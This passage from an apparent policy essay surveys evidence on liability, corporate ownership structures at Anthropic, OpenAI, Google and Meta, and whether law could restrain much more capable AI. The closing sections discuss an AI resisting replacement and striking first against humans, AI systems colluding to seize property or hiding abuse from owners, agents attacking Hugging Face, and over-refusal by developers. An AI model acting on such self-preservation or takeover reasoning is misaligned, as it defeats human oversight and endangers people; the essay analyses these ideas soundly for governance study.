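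Liability can also affect safety by changing which planes people fly. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this reduced sales of new planes by 90%. Owners kept their old planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. Lawsuits may not have caused the whole fall in sales, because other things were also changing in those years. But Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes because they worried about liability, and both started again soon after Congress changed the law.

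### Doctors who can't be sued

Malpractice law should be a good test of whether liability improves care, because doctors treat millions of people and hospitals record what happens to them. The US military provides an unusually clear comparison. Active-duty service members can't sue if a military doctor on a base treats them negligently. Family members treated at the same hospital can sue, and so can service members treated at a civilian hospital.

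*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients who could sue their doctors with patients who couldn't, using the records of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. It also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and service members had to go elsewhere. Hospital patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less care and 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's summary, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). The study found no evidence that they were more likely to die or to return to hospital.

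The extra tests seem to have protected doctors more than patients. But service members are healthier than most people, so few would die even with somewhat worse care, and a small increase in harm would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary, whereas many civilian doctors earn more if they order more tests.

Most other research also fails to find that malpractice liability improves care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths among patients other than mothers and babies, 15 found no link with the risk of being sued. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed over 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that capping damages for pain and suffering generally didn't make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association,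 whose members would benefit from such caps, helped fund that paper.

One exception is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped damages. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, an early version of the study compared five states that introduced caps with 26 others and found 10–15% more of these injuries in the five.

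The studies probably disagree for several reasons. Zabinski and Black counted injuries that good care should prevent, while many other studies counted deaths, which usually depend more on how ill the patient was. Insurers pay most malpractice claims, so a cap saves the individual doctor little. Doctors also often don't know the law. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial that accompanied the 37-study review, warns that the review may lean towards finding no effect because it pooled studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of other measures of liability, such as claims and insurance premiums.

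It may also matter which part of the law changes. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?*, found that care may improve when a state begins holding doctors to a higher clinical standard, but found no sign that it gets worse when a state caps damages. The improvement was in places where care had been poor. Unlike a change in the size of awards, a new standard specifies what doctors should do differently.

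Even research on car accidents, which are common and usually easy to explain, hasn't settled whether liability improves safety. Jotwell counts nearly a dozen attempts to measure whether liability makes drivers safer and describes the results as mixed.

### Research and new products

Low or moderate liability costs may encourage innovation, although companies often warn that liability will stifle it. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that, among American manufacturers, low or moderate liability costs were associated with more new products, and very high costs with fewer. At the average level of liability, these costs raised research spending, relative to the size of the business, by 15%. Most of the effect was on research into products rather than manufacturing methods, as one would expect if companies were trying to design safer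 goods. But industries with high liability costs may do more research for other reasons, and more research doesn't necessarily make products safer.

American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued over the finished devices. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that this caused innovation in implants to fall sharply compared with similar technologies, but didn't significantly change the suppliers' own patenting of polymers.

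This pattern makes sense if the suppliers could leave the implant business. Suppose a chemical company with billions of dollars in sales earns $1 million a year from implant makers, and now expects those sales to bring $5 million a year in legal costs. It will stop selling to implant makers and keep inventing polymers for its other customers. The implant makers lose a material they need, even though their own liability hasn't changed.

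The two studies are compatible, because a manufacturer that earns most of its money from a product has good reason to spend more on making it safer, while a supplier that earns little from it has good reason to stop supplying it. Galasso and Luo wrote for the Cato Institute (2024) that "surprisingly little empirical evidence" supports the general claim that liability discourages innovation, and that two earlier studies had linked higher liability risk to more research and patenting. Their implant study covers one severe shock in one industry, and it can't be used to estimate how many of the lost implants would have hurt people.

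### How AI compares

AI differs from these industries in ways that affect how well liability can work. The table gives a rough comparison, with separate rows for everyday AI accidents and AI catastrophes because the two have little in common.

| Industry | How often accidents happen | Tracing the cause | Worst case | Pace of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic waste | Often, but the harm can take years to appear | Hard, with nearly a dozen defendants in an average Superfund claim | Cleanups costing billions of dollars | Slow |
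| Texas oil and gas wells | Often | Usually easy, because each well has an operator | Serious local pollution | Slow |
| Small aircraft | About 13% of planes had an accident in 22 years | Fairly easy, because officials investigate crashes | The loss of everyone aboard and some people on the ground | Slow, with planes flying for decades |
| Medicine | Often | Hard, because patients were already ill | Usually one patient at a time | Moderate |
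| Medical implants | Fairly often | Moderate | Many patients with the same faulty device | Moderate |
| Everyday AI harm | Often | Easy for a wrong answer, hard for a scam | Many people with the same faulty model | New models every few months |
| AI catastrophe | None so far | Unknown | More than the whole industry could pay | New models every few months |

Most of the research is relevant to the everyday harms. Doctors who fear lawsuits order tests that patients don't need, and AI developers could similarly make their products give pointless warnings and refuse to answer harmless questions about medicine or law. Such refusals can do harm, as Hugging Face discovered when commercial AI tools wouldn't help it analyse the attack on its own servers. Frakes and Jena's finding suggests that courts could get better results by making clear what a careful developer does than by increasing damages.

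The aircraft study supports De Chiara and colleagues' prediction that professionals will check an AI system less if its developer pays for mistakes. That is a good reason to leave some of the cost with users who can check the output. The finding is much less relevant to outsiders. A pilot can decide not to fly at night, but someone whose voice is cloned by a scammer has no such choice, so taking away that person's right to sue would prevent few accidents.

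A developer that supplies a general model for other companies' products is in much the same position as the polymer suppliers. If it earns $1 million from start-ups that make medical software and fears $5 million in claims, it can forbid medical uses in its terms of service without hurting its own research. Critics and supporters of liability could therefore both miss most of the lost innovation if they look only at spending by the big developers. There is also a risk that people will turn to less safe models. If liability makes the newest AI models expensive or hard to get, some people will keep using older ones or run open-weight models with the safeguards removed, much as some pilots turned to homebuilt planes.

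Texas's experience with small drillers is the most encouraging precedent for everyday harm. A small company that uses AI agents to handle its customers' money, like a small driller, could easily cause more damage than it can pay for. Once insurers have seen enough claims to know which precautions work, requiring such companies to carry insurance could make them behave better or push the riskiest out of the market. But AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to learn which precautions work, because last year's claims may involve a model that nobody uses any more.

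### The little we know about catastrophes

We can learn much about catastrophes only from the studies of companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause, because these examine what owners do when they won't bear the full cost. Akey and Appel's study, the most useful of these, found that subsidiaries took less care at their plants after the law stopped making parent companies pay for the harm. The financially weakest companies seem to have changed the most. This supports proposals to make more of the owners' wealth available to victims. Ringleb and Wiggins's work suggests how companies might respond, for instance by moving their most dangerous AI projects into a separate company with few assets.

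The size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. The largest Superfund claim that Akey and Appel mention was for $4.8 billion, against a chemical company that went bankrupt and paid only a fraction of it. A $1 trillion disaster would cost about 200 times as much. Toxic waste also stays in the ground, where officials can find it, and by 1998 the industry had almost two decades of experience with the Superfund law. Managers who cut spending on pollution control knew roughly what might go wrong, whereas an AI developer may face a failure that has never happened. None of these studies shows how companies respond to liability for harm they have never seen and don't expect.

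Slow court rulings are another problem for fast-moving technology. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI took about 15 months to reach a settlement, and no court decided who was liable. A frontier developer that waited that long to learn what the law required would probably have replaced its model several times, while an aircraft maker could still be selling the same plane.

### No measurements from AI itself

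As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that measures how lawsuits or liability rules have changed AI companies' conduct. Individual examples can't show this either. If a chatbot company starts checking users' ages after a family sues, it may be responding to the lawsuit, but it may also be worried about newspapers, Congress or the app stores.

Liability's effect on AI safety will be hard to measure. Akey and Appel could compare plants in different parts of the country, but an AI developer usually releases the same model in every state. California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it does, could change how a developer trains the model it also sells in Texas, so researchers couldn't use Texas as a comparison. There are also very few frontier developers, and AI has no equivalent of the aviation accident records that Helland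 and Tabarrok used. Reported incidents might rise after a tough new law simply because victims had a new reason to come forward.

Deployers would be easier to study. Thousands of hospitals, banks and shops use AI under different state laws, and many keep records of their mistakes. A researcher could compare how often hospitals on either side of California's border check an AI system's reading of a scan, before and after the law changed.

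## Does it matter who owns an AI company?

Liability changes what an owner pays for harm. Another approach is to change who owns or controls the company, or what its owners are entitled to, in the hope that its leaders will aim for more than maximum profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried this. Google and Meta have ordinary shareholders and very powerful founders.

### Shareholders who want more than money

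The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a company should leave good works to its shareholders, who can give their dividends to any cause they like. Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this makes sense only if shareholders can undo the company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In one of their examples, Walmart sells high-capacity magazines like those used in mass shootings, and a shareholder worried about shootings would achieve more by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to a gun control campaign. Shareholders in an AI company have the same problem, because donations can't recall a model that has copied itself onto other people's servers.

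Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such choices, and even small shareholders have good reasons to vote in the public interest. For example, the developer worth $100 billion could spend $500 million to remove a 0.1% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Somebody with $100,000 of its shares would bear $500 of the cost and avoid an expected loss of $100, so the precaution would leave them $400 worse off and everybody else about $500 million better off. A shareholder who values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of a cent would value that gain to others at $500,000, far more than their own $400 loss, and would vote for the precaution.

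Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales proved a more general version of this in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). If most investors care at least a little about other people, and each has only a small stake, their votes lead a company to the choice that is best for society. Selling shares in protest works less well, because somebody who cares less can buy them.

The result depends on shareholders voting as if their own vote would decide the matter. They also have to believe that the risk is real, and the people best able to inform them work for the company. A takeover could also undo their good intentions. If a bidder who cares only about profit offers a high price, each small shareholder may sell, reasoning that a few shares won't affect the outcome. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift".

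### Investors who own some of everything

Some investors would want the precaution even if they cared only about money. Suppose a pension fund owns 5% of every listed company. Its share of the precaution's $500 million cost is $25 million, and the precaution saves it an expected $5 million on its shares in the developer. If $500 billion of the uncompensated harm would fall on other listed companies, the precaution also saves the fund an expected $25 million on its shares in those companies. The fund comes out $5 million ahead, while an investor who owned 5% of the developer and nothing else would lose $20 million.

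The fund's interest still differs from the public's. If only $200 billion of the harm fell on listed companies, the fund would save $15 million in total and vote against the precaution, no matter how many people the disaster killed.

A fund that owns every developer also cares less about which one wins the race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this is lower enmity, which makes the race safer. Shared ownership may be worse for customers, because owners who care less about which company wins have less reason to want any of them to cut prices.

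The leading AI companies give such investors very little say. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), when Anthropic went public it sold shares privately to seven large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it has a reason to care about the industry as a whole. But the shares sold privately were all Class N, which carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers do have some power through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

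Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry votes, but the prospectus warns that their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

### Founders with most of the votes

Founders control Google and Meta as well. According to the companies' 2025 proxy statements, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a little over half the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% at Meta. This arrangement has become common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

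A founder with a large stake has a stronger financial reason than a small shareholder to refuse the $500 million precaution. With 10% of the company, the founder would pay $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $10 million. To vote for the precaution, the founder would have to value a stranger's dollar at more than seven cents, while a small shareholder would have to value it at only a tiny fraction of a cent.

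Some founders may care that much. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg estimates each founder's holdings at about 240 million shares, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left. The pledge weakens the desire for personal wealth, but a founder who plans to spend the $17 billion on curing diseases may want it just as much as one who plans to keep it.

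Founders can also have motives that their shareholders don't share, such as wanting to be first or believing that the world will be safer if their company wins. That belief is especially hard to check because anyone who holds it can count every commercial success as a gain for safety. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that helps to build better AI, and the company predicts that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. He also thinks the prospectus understates how much the company would give up for safety.

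At Google or Meta, managers decide whether to release a model. The board can overrule them, and the founders have enough votes to replace the board. So a founder could almost certainly stop a dangerous release, and nobody inside the company could stop a founder who was determined to go ahead with one.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its stated purpose in the prospectus is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must also consider the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, which would include outsiders such as the supplier with the scrambled records.

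The law on public benefit corporations doesn't specify how much weight directors should give each interest. It also changes less than it may seem to, because courts already give the directors of ordinary companies wide discretion. Google's board, for example, could lawfully hold back a dangerous model to protect the company's reputation. Being a public benefit corporation matters more when somebody offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have violated the directors' duties to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. A public benefit corporation's directors could have taken that concern into account.

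Anthropic didn't think this discretion was enough, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company. By Zinner's account, the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The founders elect the other three through a single Class F share, which gives them their narrow majority of the general vote but no claim on profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

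The trustees choose their successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. The trust has five seats, and Lichtenberg lists four trustees: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a body for good governance.

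Suppose Anthropic's chief executive wants to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. The trustees can't simply forbid it. Popular AI notes that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that under the company's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. But if the plan relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose similar dangers, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

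This exception could be valuable because it covers one of the most tempting excuses in a race. But it comes from a policy that Anthropic wrote and can revise. In every other case, the trustees would have to act through the board, either by persuading their four directors to overrule the chief executive or by replacing any who refused.

Replacing the directors could be slow, and the trust might not get its way on all four seats. According to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), if the trust nominates somebody for one particular seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and let employees decide instead. In a serious dispute, the committee and the employees could therefore leave the trust with three directors of its choosing instead of four.

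Even before the share sale, the trust hadn't used all of its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

The trust can also be changed without its consent. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described a safeguard that would allow this if a large enough majority of shareholders agreed. Mowshowitz reads the new rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trust is weakest when the company is most united behind its leaders, as it might be if everyone believed a delay would let a rival win. He expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left. The founders' special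 share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

Sharma suggests another test of whether a board can afford to say no, which is to calculate what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic passes it for now. Its share sale has made a short delay easier to afford, though it has made a permanent slowdown harder. Zinner reports that the company completed the sale in November and expects to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days, so it could pay those bills through a delay even if the delayed model earned nothing. But it has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it on computing, and can't do that without enormous growth.

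### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so at first it had no owners in Hansmann's sense. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, with the nonprofit in control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used that control to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was back within days, while most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review later found that the board had fired him because of a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety.

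OpenAI's directors had the legal right to fire Altman, and no shareholder could outvote them. But nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Their departure would have left the board in control of a company with almost no staff.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a promise that the directors would consider only the business's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and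 security.

These powers over a particular release are stronger than those of Anthropic's trust. The chief executive still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough, but a committee outside the business can reverse that decision without first replacing anybody. The safety promise also goes further than public benefit status, which would let directors weigh a danger against profit.

The weakness of these powers is that many of the foundation directors who use them also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that under those conditions "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, joined that board in September 2026 and can attend the business's board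 meetings but not vote.

The foundation also has money at stake. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, which would make the foundation's 26% worth about $222 billion. If halting a release cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $11 billion that it could have spent on charity. Anthropic's trustees do not have to choose between halting a release and keeping money for charity.

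Public shareholders may soon add to the pressure. O'Brien reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June 2026, a week after Anthropic did. OpenAI had not decided when to sell shares, and said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it money, had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion to a for-profit business. His claim was for $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The verdict removed an obstacle to the share offering but did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

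### Who could sue if nobody stopped a release

| Company | Who could sue | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock | The directors failed to balance profit against the public purpose and the people affected |
| Anthropic | Trustees, the company, the founders' holding company, or investors with 10% of the relevant votes for at least a year | Somebody broke the trust agreement |
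| OpenAI | Shareholders with at least 2% of the stock | The directors failed to balance profit against the public purpose and the people affected |
| OpenAI | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI broke the conditions of its restructuring, or the foundation neglected its charitable purpose |
| Google and Meta | Shareholders | The directors made no real effort to oversee a critical danger |

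Going public made Anthropic easier to sue. Delaware lets shareholders enforce the duty to balance if they hold at least 2% of a public benefit corporation. If the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough when that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's June valuation, 2% would cost $17 billion. A suit against either company would be hard to win, because a court will accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a result that some sensible person could approve. A court would probably accept the argument that a safer company must stay ahead of reckless rivals.

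The last kind of claim in the table can also be brought against Anthropic's and OpenAI's directors, and it has had some success. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. They settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing. The threat of such a suit may lead directors to set up a safety committee and read its reports, but the suit comes after the disaster and compensates the company rather than the victims.

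Outsiders can't use any of these routes. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation's directors owe no duty to people merely because its public purpose concerns them. If an AI agent scrambles someone's records, that person still has to prove negligence or a defective product, whoever owns the company. For OpenAI, the attorneys general are the only people in the table who represent the public. They can act before anyone gets hurt, but only if they find out about the danger.

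### Sharing the gains

Several proposals would change who receives an AI company's profits. A company can give away most of its profits and still release a dangerous model, so these proposals differ from proposals about control, though people often discuss the two together.

OpenAI's original cap limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything more going to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring, when investors and the nonprofit received ordinary shares. Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion under such a cap, entitling them to the first $1 trillion. If the company is worth $852 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap, but a 26% stake is worth about $222 billion. If the company becomes worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under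 the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake.

A cap can also make investors more cautious. Suppose they must choose between a careful release that will earn $50 billion and a reckless one with an even chance of earning $200 billion or bankrupting the company. The reckless release is worth $100 billion on average, so they prefer it. If a cap limits what they can keep to $80 billion, the reckless release is worth only $40 billion to them, and they prefer the careful one. But a cap has this effect only if investors expect to reach it, so one set at 100 times their investment leaves most decisions unchanged.

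Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a version for the whole industry in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Companies would promise to give away part of any profits that amounted to a substantial fraction of the world's output. The promise costs little when a company makes it, because such profits seem unlikely. It could make a race safer if each developer expected to benefit from a rival's success, since that would reduce the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But it gives nobody the right to stop a release, and a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying.

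Anthropic has made a smaller commitment of this kind. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for the public benefit, according to Lichtenberg. They are Class N shares, so the fund has no more say over Anthropic's models than Amazon does.

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026 by proposing a national fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*). If the shares carried votes and the government used them on citizens' behalf, it should favour the $500 million precaution, because the fund would bear $250 million of the cost while citizens could avoid up to $1 billion of expected harm. A private owner with the same stake could ignore most of that harm.

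Governments don't always behave this way when they own something. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared publicly and privately owned facilities subject to American clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to penalise them. A government that relied on AI dividends to pay for pensions might also hesitate to block a profitable model. Taxing AI profits would share the gains without making officials part-owners of the companies they regulate, although the treasury would still lose revenue if a model were delayed.

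### Have the special forms changed any decisions?

Owners affect how companies behave in other industries. Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues found in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024) that after private equity firms bought a nursing home, its short-stay Medicare patients became about 11% more likely to die. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster compared companies' greenhouse gas emissions in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (2020). Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute or incur federal penalties, but private companies backed by investment firms were no better than listed ones. Listed companies with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, as one would expect if diversified investors care about harm to the rest of their portfolios. The pollution results are correlations, which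 could arise because cleaner companies attract different owners.

Neither study examines a trust or charity that controls a trillion-dollar company. ABC News names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva among the few listed public benefit corporations. All three are far smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI, and none makes a product that the company's founders describe as a possible threat to humanity.

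The early history of chatbots suggests that a company's legal form doesn't decide much. Google, an ordinary company, was more cautious than OpenAI, which had a nonprofit board, apparently because Google had more to lose. By 2022 Google had built capable chatbots but was slow to release them, partly because its managers feared for its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, later said that the board had learned about the release from Twitter.

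In 2026 OpenAI shelved a model after safety tests and Anthropic delayed a training run, both at some cost. But managers announced these decisions, and there is no public sign that the foundation's committee or the trust forced either one. The special forms may still have helped. Amodei can delay training without worrying that shareholders will replace him, and directors the trust chose may be more willing to support him. But it is equally possible that people who already cared about safety both set up the trust and ordered the delay. To know whether the forms matter, we would need a case in which managers wanted to go ahead and the trustees or the committee stopped them.

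Some dangerous decisions might never come to such a test. The clearest power of OpenAI's safety committee is to halt a release, but a company could use a model internally even if it didn't trust the model enough to release it. The model could still do harm, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did during an internal test. Anthropic's safety policy covers development as well as deployment, but the chief executive and one other official usually make the final judgment.

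Employees may be a stronger check than the charters. In 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and got their chief executive back within days. Staff who thought a model too dangerous could make the same threat to stop it, but many own shares, so they would be risking a lot of their own money. At Anthropic, staff may also get to vote on one of the trust's directors.

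## Would property rights and liability still work with much more capable AI?

An owner's self-interest can protect the public only if the people who pay for harm can change what the AI system does and a court can make them pay. More capable AI could undermine both conditions, though different arguments for this apply at different levels of ability. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) divides AI systems into three levels of power. People can reliably control a low-power system, however badly its goals conflict with theirs. A high-power system could defeat humanity with almost no risk to itself. Moderate-power systems cover the wide range in between, roughly around human ability. They might escape human control but could still lose a fight with humans.

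Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, classify today's AI systems as low-power and point out that a company can switch off GPT-4 instantly. But GPT-4 is an old model, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for six days. The attack suggests that companies' control over their AI systems is already imperfect, even if those agents were trying to finish a task rather than resist their owner.

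### The case for relying on ordinary law

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson, who proposed the formula for near misses, expects competition, property law and liability to restrain AI systems much as they restrain companies. Large companies and governments can already solve problems far beyond any individual's ability, yet most obey the law most of the time. Hanson expects many organisations to supply many AI systems, each with close competitors. If a system misbehaves, its supplier loses customers and may owe damages, so suppliers have good reason to test their systems in unusual situations and watch for deception.

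In Hanson's view, an AI failure mostly hurts the organisation that made or used the system, just as a manager's theft hurts a firm's owners. Where outsiders could suffer more, he would extend liability and perhaps require insurance. The Hugging Face breach hurt outsiders, so his argument depends on lawmakers making those changes.

AI systems might also join together and take what people own. Hanson replies that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings, but they don't, and he doubts that kindness is the main reason. People fear punishment and disapproval. Anyone who joins the first such grab also has to worry about becoming a victim of the next, and the same would be true of AI systems.

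In *Prefer Law to Values*, an older Overcoming Bias post, Hanson extends the argument to robots vastly more capable than people. He compares living among them to retiring to a foreign country, where a retiree has few skills to sell and mostly needs the locals to respect property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they applied to people, he argues, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

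One weakness of the comparison is that workers expect to be old one day, and many love their parents, but no AI system will become a human retiree. Punishment also works only while somebody is strong enough to impose it. This hardly matters for low-power systems, because their owners stay in charge and the law can be applied to them. For moderate-power systems, Hanson's argument needs both punishment and the fear of setting a precedent. For high-power systems, it can rely only on the fear of setting a precedent.

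### Why companies need the law

*Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, a reply to Hanson, objects that he assumes AI systems will follow the legal order "instead of bypassing, hijacking, or destroying it". A company can't do without that order because it needs courts to make its customers pay, banks to hold its money and police to protect its buildings. It also consists of people, who can go to prison and want to live in a functioning country. Managers trying to overthrow the courts would have to persuade thousands of employees to help. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that institutions often avoid illegal acts because their staff might refuse or tell the public, and that a fully automated institution would lose this restraint.

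AI systems need electricity, chips and repairs. While people supply these, even a very intelligent system has a reason to keep society running. The objection that property rights and liability would fail with much more capable AI is therefore decisive only for systems powerful enough to meet these needs without people.

Trouble could start earlier, when a system can serve its own goals without its owner noticing. An owner can't prevent abuse they can't see, however large the damages. Hanson expects some abuse of this kind. He compares it to agency rents, which are what managers take for themselves when distant owners can't see what is going on, and thinks owners would have to give AI systems incentives to limit it, as they do with managers. He adds that the economic literature doesn't support the fear that these rents grow with the gap in intelligence. But that literature is about people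 managing other people, so it is weak evidence about a far larger gap.

### Why both sides would strike first

Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property and has no rights or duties. If its goals overlap only partly with the developer's, the developer would rather replace it with a system whose goals overlap more, and the law allows this. A system that can plan ahead would foresee being replaced, and it would achieve more of its goals if people could no longer stop it. It would also foresee that the police and the army would side with the developer, so it would be in conflict with everyone.

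Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and the AI. Each side can attack, meaning try to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Each side's payoff measures how far it achieves its goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for humans |
| The AI leaves humans alone | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for humans | 3,000 each |

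Humans and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would do better with peace than with war, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans have the same incentive to attack, so both sides attack and get 1,000.

The order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values, and that order depends on the assumption that attackers have the advantage. If good security cut the gain from a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500, neither side would want to break an established peace, even under present law. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

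Threatening the AI with a punishment such as a fine doesn't help in this game, because the AI already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted or retrained would help a little. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans would then exploit the AI's work within limits, leaving 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for themselves. The AI would rather obey than fight, which would get it 1,000, and humans would rather exploit the AI than leave it alone, which would get them 3,000.

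This peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both sides. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AI from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw the right whenever it became expensive.

### What contracts are meant to change

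A treaty between humans and AI systems not to fight would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the case. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Under present law, the customer could refuse to provide the computing time, and the AI's owner could confiscate whatever the AI received. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrongfully harm them. That would make them, like companies, legal persons, which Chesterman (2026) defines as entities capable of holding rights and duties.

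Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful attack is worth 5,000. The two sides can trade repeatedly, and after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for humans |
| The AI trades | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for humans | More than 5,000 each |

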